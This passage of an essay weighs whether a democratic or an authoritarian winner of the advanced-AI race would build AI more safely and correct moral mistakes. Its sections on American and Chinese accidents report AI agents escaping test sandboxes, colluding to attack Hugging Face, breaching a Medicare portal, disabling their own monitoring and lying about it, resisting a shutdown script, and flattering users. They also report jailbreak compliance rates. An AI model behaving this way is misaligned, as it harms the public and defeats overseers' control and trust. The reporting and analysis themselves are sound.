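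These figures come from only 1,084 of the original respondents. The researchers removed people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also removed people who badly contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80% of humanity deserved very happy lives and 60% deserved eternal pain. This changed some results a lot. Before the filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, while afterward a quarter of those remaining said at least 10%.

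One critic argued that if so many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly, those who passed the attention checks were probably less careful than the Americans too. The researchers replied that careless people would rarely give the right combination of answers by accident, and that the main results stayed much the same without the checks. Their reply is convincing for people who clicked at random. They would give that combination only about 4% of the time, since three of the seven possible answers to the question about hell count as agreement and "forever" was one of 11 possible durations, so they would tend to lower the Chinese figure. The reply is less convincing for people who agree with almost any statement, because they could raise the figure.

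The comparison between countries has other problems. The researchers recruited British and American respondents mainly through one online platform and those in the other four countries mainly through another, so the platforms may explain some of the difference. The filtered sample averages only about 180 people per country, so a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. Some respondents may also have meant only that they strongly disapprove of evil people. The survey gives some reason to worry that extreme views are fairly common in both countries, but little reason to think they are much more common in China.

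It shows even less about China's rulers, because Chinese citizens do not choose the Politburo, whose members are a tiny and unusual group. Public opinion would matter more in a democracy, where politicians can win votes by promising harsh punishments. But a minority of 10 to 14% cannot win a national election alone, while an autocrat with such views would not need anyone else's vote.

### One ruler or a committee?

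Some autocracies give one person nearly all the power, and others divide it among senior members of a party. If one senior official in ten is dangerous, a ruler picked at random from these officials has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A committee of seven picked the same way has only about a 0.3% chance of having a majority of dangerous members. The real difference is smaller, because officials choose colleagues who resemble them, and one ruthless member can frighten or remove the rest, as Stalin did in the Politburo, which also began with seven members.

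After Mao died, Chinese leaders tried to prevent another one-man dictatorship. Deng Xiaoping still dominated the party for years, but from the 1990s the general secretary shared most big decisions with the Politburo Standing Committee. Its members usually retired if they were 68 or older at the time of a party congress. Hu Jintao took over as general secretary in 2002 and handed the job to Xi Jinping ten years later, without a purge like the one that followed Mao's death.

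Xi has removed many of these limits since 2012. His anti-corruption campaign punished more than a million officials, many of whom were corrupt, but it also removed powerful rivals and frightened others. In 2017 the party wrote his name and "thought" into its constitution, and he did not promote an obvious successor. He then abolished the limit on presidential terms. In 2022 he took a third term as party leader at 69 and filled the Standing Committee with his allies. In 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below him in the military command.

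The change makes Xi's character matter more than Hu's did, though none of this proves that Xi has malevolent traits, and there is no reliable test of his personality. It also makes the next succession more dangerous. Xi is 73, and if he dies or falls ill without an agreed successor, his colleagues may have to fight for the job, and such contests favour ruthless people.

The CCP could still have done harm under collective leadership, because a committee offers no protection from a cruel policy that most of its members support. Party leaders kept the one-child policy under several general secretaries, for example. The main advantage of collective leadership is that members can stop or replace a leader who becomes much worse than they are, but only while each of them has some power of his own. If the army's AI obeyed the chairman alone, the other members would be little more than advisers.

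## Which kind of regime would build advanced AI more safely?

American AI companies publish more about the dangers of their models than Chinese companies do, but this may be mainly because they are ahead, not because they are in a democracy. Democracy's clearest advantage in safety is that the public is more likely to hear about an accident. An autocracy can stop a dangerous project faster if its rulers hear about the danger and want to stop the project.

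Since the winner's values matter only if it keeps control of its AI, a big enough difference in safety could outweigh a difference in values. Suppose the future is worth 80 points under a democracy that keeps control of its AI, 50 under an autocracy that keeps control, and nothing if humans lose control:

- Democracy with a 50% chance of keeping control: 0.5 × 80 = 40 points
- Autocracy with a 90% chance of keeping control: 0.9 × 50 = 45 points

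The autocracy scores higher here, but only because it is so much safer. If its chance of building AI safely were below 80%, it would score lower than the democracy. If the democracy's chance were 90%, the democracy would score 72, more than even an autocracy that was certain to build AI safely.

### The case that China is less careful

Anthropic made this case in its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter limits on their access to chips, so its evidence needs checking, but others agree with it on this point. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that Chinese labs acknowledge the practice of testing for dangerous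 capabilities but have not systematically adopted it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a big AI conference in Shanghai, says the labs generally treat safety as a matter of following rules, not as a research priority.

The most striking number Anthropic cites comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that agents built on R1-0528 were 12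 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

CAISI was not neutral. The White House had asked it to assess "adversary AI", and the commerce secretary said the results showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so its tests did not cover any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

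American models have done badly on such tests too. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 failed on all of them, but Meta's Llama 3.1 failed on 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 86%. Resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend on how much work a company puts into it, and some American companies had put in little.

These tests also measure misuse, which is a different problem from loss of control. A model that helps criminals is dangerous, but it isn't necessarily likely to escape human control. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests frontier models, reported in the May 2026 issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

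Newer tests have examined the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. Anthropic cites an "independent assessment" from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than American models. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary of the study, the researchers included members of Anthropic's own fellowship programme, so the study may be less independent than Anthropic's description suggests. The summary also says that one tester retrained the model in about ten hours, for under $500, and cut its refusals from 100% to 5%.

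In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the next version, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results compare the models' ability but not their safeguards. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The Chinese model, which had weaker safeguards, was therefore also less dangerous.

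Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs often let anyone download their models' weights. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. Dangerous abilities soon become available this way. According to AISI, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as an Anthropic model from four months earlier. But open weights also let outsiders find a model's faults, and labs in democracies release them too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

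### Rules and orders to stop

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. It has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, synthetic likenesses since January 2023, generative AI since August 2023 and the labelling of AI-generated content since September 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)). Under the 2023 rules, companies must pass a security assessment before offering some kinds of chatbot to the public. In 2025, President Trump revoked an order that had required developers of prominent models to carry out safety tests, and Congress had passed no binding AI law by early 2026 (*Bounding the Black Box* (2026)). A presidential order of June 2026 began to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes these as voluntary and incomplete.

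China's rules, though, are largely about what AI may say rather than about preventing catastrophes, and regulators have paid much more attention to politically sensitive output than to AI escaping human control. The generative AI rules also cover services for the public but not internal research and use, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without the assessment that a public chatbot needs. American state laws have the same gap.

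Chinese policy is starting to change. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for risk monitoring and safety assessments of AI (*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026)). Jordan Mills reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) that the internet regulator extended its safety guidance to AI agents and open models in September, though the punishments Mills describes were for breaking labelling rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that officials plan standards covering an AI system's whole life, partly to address loss of control, but have given no timetable. However, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (*AI Safety in China #24*).

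China's greater advantage may be its ability to stop things without a new law. In spring 2021 the country had almost half of the world's bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of computers. The government ordered it to stop, and by July researchers at Cambridge University could detect none. Few democracies could close an industry that fast. But by September the researchers traced about a fifth of the world's mining to China, where miners had carried on in secret.

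An order can also push a project forward. If the party leader decided that China had to have superintelligence within a year, no court or newspaper could object, and an engineer who thought the project unsafe would have nobody to appeal to.

American companies have sometimes voluntarily paused or delayed AI training. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Executives whom voters cannot replace made these decisions, and the companies could reverse them.

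### What happened after American accidents

The accountability argument is that journalists, courts and independent experts in a democracy find dangerous mistakes and force companies to fix them. The American accidents of 2026 are a good test of this claim.

In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. An investigation by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI risks, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test awarded points. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May and June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses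 four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026). Later that month it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) also examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. If the models'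 limited ability is the main protection, that protection will disappear as they improve.

So the leading democracy is not building AI safely, but outsiders know this in detail and some have acted on it. METR and OpenAI both published reports on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks. METR could publish an unflattering review of one of America's most valuable companies without fear of the police. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

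The system worked much less well for Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is a democracy and a close American ally, yet it went three months without a warning, which might have been far too long if the agent had done something worse.

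Outsiders also depended on the companies for much of what they learned. OpenAI decided when to publish most of its cases, and METR could judge Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic showed it the withheld examples. California sued four months after the attack, which is soon enough to make companies more careful about their next tests but too late to stop an accident in progress.

### Why silence from China proves little

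Far fewer accidents at Chinese companies are publicly known. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 used a configuration error to get out of a British test environment and onto the internet. The escape did no direct harm, and a firm called Frontier Security made it public. In December MiniMax, another Chinese lab, said that its M4 model had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reported this as a sign of the industry's responsibility.

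Fewer accident reports from China would be reassuring only if accidents there usually became public. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a country's labs had a serious accident this year. If the public hears about 90% of such accidents, a year without news lowers that chance to 9%. If the public hears about only 20%, a year without news lowers it to just 44%.

China's record with epidemics suggests that it may be more like the second country. In early April 2003 the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS, a deadly new lung disease. A retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that a single military hospital had 60. Later that month the party sacked the minister and the mayor of Beijing and admitted to hundreds of cases. It then quarantined thousands of people, built a hospital in about a week and had the outbreak under control by the end of June. The government acted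 effectively once it stopped hiding the problem, but the delay had let the disease spread. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19.

Secrecy can mislead rulers as well as the public, as it did during the Great Leap Forward. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes a similar hypothetical case with AI, in which labs and local officials press regulators to overlook an unreported training run or a rigged test. Beijing then couldn't halt a dangerous project because it wouldn't know about the danger.

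Chinese AI companies do face some outside scrutiny, however. In November 2026 Concordia AI published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It tried this in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week later DeepSeek published a policy for managing such risks. Foreigners can also test Chinese models once companies release them. But neither Chinese nor foreign testers can easily see what happens to unreleased models, where a loss of control might begin.

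### Regime type or second place?

Even if Chinese labs are less careful today, that may be because they are behind, have fewer chips and perhaps feel that they are in a race, rather than because of their government. The comparison here is with an authoritarian state that has already caught up, so some of these causes would no longer apply.

| Possible cause | What it could explain | Would it affect an authoritarian winner? |
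|---|---|---|
| Being behind | Few tests for dangerous abilities; open weights as a way to attract users | No |
| Less computing power | Less testing | Probably not, since a winner would need a lot of it |
| Racing | Rushed releases and secrecy, in either country | Yes, if a rival was close behind |
| One-party rule | Rules centred on political content; hidden accidents; orders that stop or speed up projects | Yes |

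A company whose models are well behind has less reason to test whether they could help build a weapon, because better models are already available. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Chinese companies seem to be getting more careful as they catch up. MiniMax withheld some of M4's abilities from the public version. DeepSeek's new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026)). A model weaker than the best open one needs only the standard tests before release, while one that matches the world's best must also have a clear margin of safety. A committee approves the release of weights in the top two tiers, but its members are DeepSeek's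 own staff, joined by outside experts when the company thinks it necessary.

American latecomers have cut corners on safety too. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until August.

Chinese experts told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions make AI less safe by leaving labs with less computing power for tests. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the arithmetic is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its chip restrictions. If individual labs differed by the same ratio, tests that used 1% of an American lab's computing power would use 11% of a Chinese lab's. Chinese labs could still choose to run the tests, and publishing the results takes almost no resources.

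Racing may currently do more harm to safety in the United States than in China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and hinders cooperation between rivals. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, judging by its public statements and actions, and point out that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies lobbying their government. The Trump administration has used the fear of falling behind to argue against regulation. Companies' freedom to lobby is part of American democracy, so this danger is partly a product of the regime. But other democracies have made different choices. The European Union has passed a binding AI law, although Mills reports that it has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until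 December 2027 and August 2028.

One-party rule itself therefore makes accidents easier to hide, but it also makes it easier to stop a project by order. Early warning probably matters more than the power to stop a project, because nobody can stop a danger they don't know about, so a democratic winner would probably be somewhat safer, all else equal. The evidence for this is thin, and the advantage could easily disappear if the democracy was racing and the autocracy was not. Nothing in either country's record suggests that an autocracy would be 40 percentage points better at keeping control, as assumed in the example above.

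The size of the lead may matter more than who holds it. Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable American lead would let the United States slow down and spend the extra time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration wants to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, so it might not use its lead that way. China would have to overtake a rival with far more chips, so its lead would probably be narrow, and Beijing would then have the same reason to hurry that Washington has now.

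## Which kind of regime is likelier to correct its moral mistakes?

Democracies are probably better at correcting moral mistakes, because people can say publicly that the majority is wrong and organise to change the law. But the corrections have often taken generations, and they have mostly helped groups that could speak for themselves. How much this advantage matters in the long run depends partly on whether people who think hard about ethics from different starting points end up agreeing, which is an unsettled philosophical question.

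### Missed progress as the main loss

Nearly every past society accepted something that most people now find appalling, so ours is very unlikely to be the first to get everything right. A regime that ruled for millions of years by today's values would repeat today's mistakes on a vast scale, even if it were peaceful and rich. On this view, the worst thing about an authoritarian regime winning control of advanced AI may be that it would never correct those mistakes, rather than its immediate cruelty.

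Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic account of how people correct such mistakes. Mill thought human judgement deserves trust only because our errors are "corrigible", and that we need discussion as well as experience to correct them. We can rely on an opinion if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it. A government that silences an opinion may be suppressing the truth, which deprives later generations of it as well as the present one. Mill thought absolute princes were especially likely to go wrong, because they are used to deference and feel sure of nearly all their opinions.

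The philosopher Karl Popper put more weight on elections. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, he restated the theory of his 1945 book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (Popper, 1988). He wanted to replace the old question of who should rule with the practical question of how to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. He did not claim that majorities are usually right. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, add that voters don't need to recognise the best policy in advance, only to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. They expect this to matter more in future, when nobody will know which policies work and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad one for centuries.

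Elections are best at correcting mistakes that hurt voters, and they do much less for people who can't vote, such as American slaves. To correct a mistake like slavery, somebody has to persuade the people who benefit from it or force them to stop, so the freedom to argue, which Mill defended, matters more here than the freedom to vote, which Popper emphasized.

The philosopher William MacAskill extended the argument to the far future in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He would rather avoid locking in any values, but if some are going to be locked in, he wants them to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). His ideal is a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson objects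 in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any authority strong enough to protect such a period could lock in values itself.

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) applies this reasoning to China. OscarD tentatively expects the average person to live fairly well under a CCP with superintelligence, and perhaps more freely than now, because a secure party would have less to fear from dissent. OscarD thinks the main loss would be moral innovation. The best futures may look very different from the present, and a few all-powerful party leaders would be worse than a liberal society at taking strange new ideas seriously.

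OscarD also has the impression that most moral innovation in recent centuries began in the West, but this gives the West too much credit. More than two thousand years before the English utilitarians, the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught that people should care about everyone impartially, and modern Europe produced fascism as well as women's suffrage. The argument is stronger if it relies on how free people are to disagree, which varies a lot within both Western and Chinese traditions.

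### How past corrections happened

In 1787, twelve men in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Within five years, about 390,000 people had signed petitions against it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in most of the empire, 46 years after the campaign began. Britain was hardly a democracy, since only about one man in five could vote even after the reform of 1832, but campaigners relied on their freedom to publish, meet and petition. Enslaved people also put pressure on Parliament, especially through a huge revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831.

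More white men could vote in the United States, but it did worse at ending slavery. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery, and Southern states banned abolitionist writings. The country ended slavery only after a civil war.

American women held their first convention on women's rights in 1848 and won the vote nationwide in 1920. Switzerland was even slower, although its citizens vote directly on more questions than almost anyone else. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by two to one in 1959 and accepted it by about the same margin in 1971. American opinion on same-sex marriage moved much faster. Gallup found that 27% supported it in 1996 and 70% in 2021.

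Autocracies have sometimes corrected moral mistakes sooner than democracies. Soviet Russia legalised sex between men in 1922, 45 years before England did. But Stalin made it a crime again in 1934, and no newspaper or campaign group could object. An autocrat can cancel a reform as easily as impose it, because neither requires persuading anyone.

All this assumes that the changes were progress, which may be circular. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that our values are a product of this history, so it naturally seems to us to have moved in the right direction. MacAskill made the same point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would celebrate the result as moral progress.

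We can partly judge whether a change corrected a moral mistake by asking the people it affected. Freed slaves did not ask to be enslaved again, and few women campaign to lose the vote. The Nazis' victims could not have endorsed the Nazis' idea of progress, because the Nazis meant to kill them. This test doesn't depend much on modern values, and the reforms that people in democracies are proudest of pass it easily.

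Forethought also doubts that the causes of past progress will continue. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, which needed educated workers, and that cause would disappear if human labour lost its economic value. Successful movements also relied on their members to protest, strike and argue. Some future victims could do none of this, for example if developers designed digital minds to enjoy servitude and never complain.

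Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and Forethought puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms at more than 70 billion by 2025. If these animals can suffer, as seems likely, this is an enormous moral disaster, and it began in democracies. Americans still eat nearly twice as much meat per person as the Chinese.

Campaigners in democracies have won some protections for farm animals, although open argument has so far made only a small difference to the animals. The European Union banned the smallest cages for hens from 2012, whereas China, which keeps about half the world's pigs, has no general law against cruelty to animals. But in 2022, after a free debate, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. Several American states have made it a crime to film secretly on farms, though courts have struck down some of these laws.

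### Taiwan and the mainland

OscarD notes that Taiwan shares China's heritage but is much more liberal and pluralistic, which suggests that the CCP, rather than "Chinese values", keeps China from being the same.

The comparison is stronger because Taiwan itself was a one-party dictatorship under martial law until 1987. In 1986 the activist Chi Chia-wei announced at a press conference that he was gay and asked the authorities to let him marry. Police arrested him, and he spent about five months in jail. He kept petitioning after Taiwan became a democracy, and in 2017 the constitutional court ruled in his favour. In a 2018 referendum, however, about 72% of voters wanted the civil code to restrict marriage to a man and a woman. The legislature therefore legalised same-sex marriage through a separate law in 2019, making Taiwan the first place in Asia to allow it.

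Within one culture and one man's lifetime, the same request led first to jail and then to a change in the law. Democracy, if it meant only majority rule, would have blocked the change. The change happened because a court and a legislature could act against the majority and activists were free to keep asking.

Mainland China legalised gay sex in 1997 and stopped classing homosexuality as a mental illness in 2001. Since then, campaigning has become harder. The organisers of Shanghai Pride ended the event in 2020 and Beijing's best-known LGBT centre closed in 2023, and neither gave a full explanation.

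Taiwan differs from the mainland in other ways that might explain its liberalism. It is more than twice as rich per person, was a Japanese colony for 50 years, and depends on the goodwill of Western democracies. Singapore's record suggests that wealth is not the whole explanation. Singapore is richer than Taiwan and about three-quarters of its citizens are ethnically Chinese, but one party has governed it since 1959. It kept a colonial ban on sex between men until 2022, then changed its constitution to stop courts from overturning its definition of marriage.

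### Would better-qualified rulers do better?

Some people think China's rulers would make better moral decisions because they are more capable. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post from April 2025, says that if the intelligence of the governing class matters, the CCP has a clear advantage over the American government.

Daniel A. Bell developed this view in *The China Model* (2015). He defends a system with local elections, experiments in the middle and "political meritocracy" at the top, where officials rise through examinations and decades of assessed work. One of his complaints about democracy is that voters neglect people who cannot vote, including foreigners and future generations. This complaint is serious because those groups are most of the people an AI winner would affect. Bell admits that China falls well short of his ideal, and that a meritocracy can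 become corrupt and rigid and lack legitimacy.

China's one-child policy is a good test of whether an authoritarian regime corrects its mistakes, because the Communist Party tried an alternative. From 1985 it let couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, have two children. Yicheng's population grew more slowly than the country's as a whole, which suggested that the one-child limit was unnecessary. The party still kept the limit for 30 years after the experiment began. Capable officials had the evidence, but the women the policy harmed could not use that evidence to campaign for change or vote against the people who ignored it.

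Tongdong Bai's *Against Political Equality* (2019) makes a Confucian case for giving more power to the able. He proposes a legislature with one elected house and another whose members qualify through examinations or a record of good service. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), argues that most voters know very little about politics because learning more would not be worth their time when one vote almost never decides an election. He thinks it may be better to give knowledgeable people more voting power.

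Bai and Brennan, neither of whom defends one-party rule, would keep freedom of speech and the rule of law, so a future Mozi or Chi Chia-wei could still make his case. If they are right, voters might need less power than they have now, but the CCP would still have trouble discovering its own errors.

Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy because they think it makes good decisions, reply that many ordinary people can be wiser together than a few experts. One of their arguments uses a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently between two options, and each has a 51% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will choose it about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each person's chance is 49%. A prejudice that most people share puts their chances below 50%, so counting more votes would make the mistake more likely.

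Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the public should choose the values of AI systems, and they raise further problems with the theorem. Real voters influence one another, so their votes are not independent. The theorem would also work for a large panel of experts, and it assumes that moral questions have correct answers. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation.

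Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) relies more on discussion and on differences in how people think. Experts with similar training tend to get stuck at the same point, and someone who thinks differently may see a way forward. Landemore has since argued for assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Ireland tried something similar in 2013, when a convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman recommended same-sex marriage. Two years later, 62% of voters approved it. Irish opinion was already moving that way, so the convention may only have sped up the change. But it shows that ordinary people can reconsider a moral tradition when they have time to discuss it.

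### Would careful reflection lead everyone to the same values?

Suppose that anyone who thought about ethics carefully enough, with good information, would reach the same values and want to act on them. A dictator would then do so too, and the type of regime would matter only if it prevented that thinking. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts believed, for this reason, that even a global dictatorship had a good chance of producing an excellent future. *AGI and Lock-in* also allows that institutions with very different values might converge if they kept studying philosophy, with only those that banned some inquiries, as a fanatic might, keeping their original values.

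Forethought itself doubts that people's moral views will converge. People today agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal, and they may disagree much more once everyone has plenty of both. Nobody has reflected for very long either, so people whose views are close now could end up far apart after much more reflection.

Moral agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, meaning that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. But the truth might be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on it. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning it, just as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If belief doesn't automatically motivate them, a ruler could learn the truth and ignore it.

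Goldstein and Salib reply that somebody who avoids other people's ideas also loses the chance to spread his own. That is a disadvantage for rulers who have to compete, but an autocrat who dominated the world could avoid every unwelcome idea and lose nothing by it.

Subjectivists believe that what is right depends on what each person would value after reflecting in their own way. If they are correct, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same values. Even two people who both wanted to create as much happiness as possible might disagree about which experiences are happiest, and so about what to fill the universe with. The values of whoever won the AI race would then matter permanently. There would be no neutral standard by which the CCP's values were mistaken, though most people might still think that a future built on them had gone badly wrong.

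A middle possibility is that a few people would find the right values and care about them. If one person in a hundred were like this, a single ruler would have a 1% chance of being one of them, while a random group of 100 people would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Forethought thinks a minority like this could achieve a lot by trading with everyone else. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar society, they could have the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and both sides would get nearly everything they wanted. But the minority would need resources that the majority could not vote away, so secure rights would matter as much as elections.

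Goldstein and Salib think the case for liberal democracy depends little on moral progress, because markets make people better off even when everyone in them is selfish. Their argument measures welfare by what people choose to buy, so it leaves out animals such as chickens. They accept that locked-in values are more worrying under other theories of welfare.

### AI advisers and AI persuasion

A ruler with advanced AI could get better moral advice than any king has had. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of how their own views would develop over millions of years of thought. An AI adviser would have no reason to fear prison for contradicting the ruler, but the people who trained it would. A Chinese engineer, for example, would risk punishment for building a system that told Xi Jinping that "Xi Jinping Thought" was wrong.

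Rulers may not want such a system anyway. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and Forethought expects many people to use AI in the same way. Democracies have this problem too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and praised bad ideas. The company said this was partly because it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. But a voter whose chatbot flatters him still meets people who disagree with him, whereas a dictator may not.

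AI can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested chatbots' political arguments on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found in 2025 that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So even where everyone is free to speak, making persuasion easier will not necessarily lead people to the truth.

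Open societies might also lose their variety of opinion if everyone consulted the same few systems. If a thousand people each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will almost certainly be right. If each person instead follows one of three equally popular AI advisers, which are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only about 65% of the time.

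Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a society could lock in its moral views without a dictator. Moral progress may depend on new generations growing up with different views, but people will be able to choose the values of the AI minds they create and perhaps of their own children. They might even alter their own minds so that they could never doubt an important belief, and neighbours could press them to do so as a sign of loyalty.

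Steingrüber and Baum recommend keeping several AI systems with different values available. A democracy could do this by preventing monopolies and letting developers choose different principles. The CCP would have to tolerate systems that disagreed with it, which it does not do now.

### Is rule without consent wrong in itself?

Even a dictator who made people happy and kept improving his values might wrong them by ruling without their consent. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagines a despot who governs perfectly. His subjects would have no say in their common affairs and would soon stop thinking or caring about them. Even if he allowed free discussion, he could withdraw it whenever he liked, so they would still be the slaves of an "indulgent" master. Popper similarly says that a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility. The philosopher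 Philip Pettit calls a master's power to interfere at will "domination", and thinks it makes people unfree even if he never uses it.

A dictator's rule might still be wrong even if people approved of it. Forethought expects that a dictator with advanced AI could design a population that sincerely supported him, so their support would not be evidence that his rule was right.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that a system's values coerce people only if they have no alternative. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its owner if everybody has to shop through the same system, but not if he can use a different assistant or walk to the shop. If one state's AI dominated the world, nobody would have an alternative, whether that state was democratic or authoritarian.

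A foreign democracy would face much the same objection, because people outside its borders could not vote it out, just as they could not vote out the CCP. Mill criticized benevolent despotism, but he worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended despotic rule abroad over peoples he considered backward.

The objection is much weaker if the democracy gives power back, as the United States did when it ended its occupation of Japan in 1952. Consent is therefore a reason to prefer a democratic winner mainly to the extent that a democracy would be more likely than an autocracy to let other countries govern themselves.

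## Is the comparison impartial, or loyalty to one's own country?

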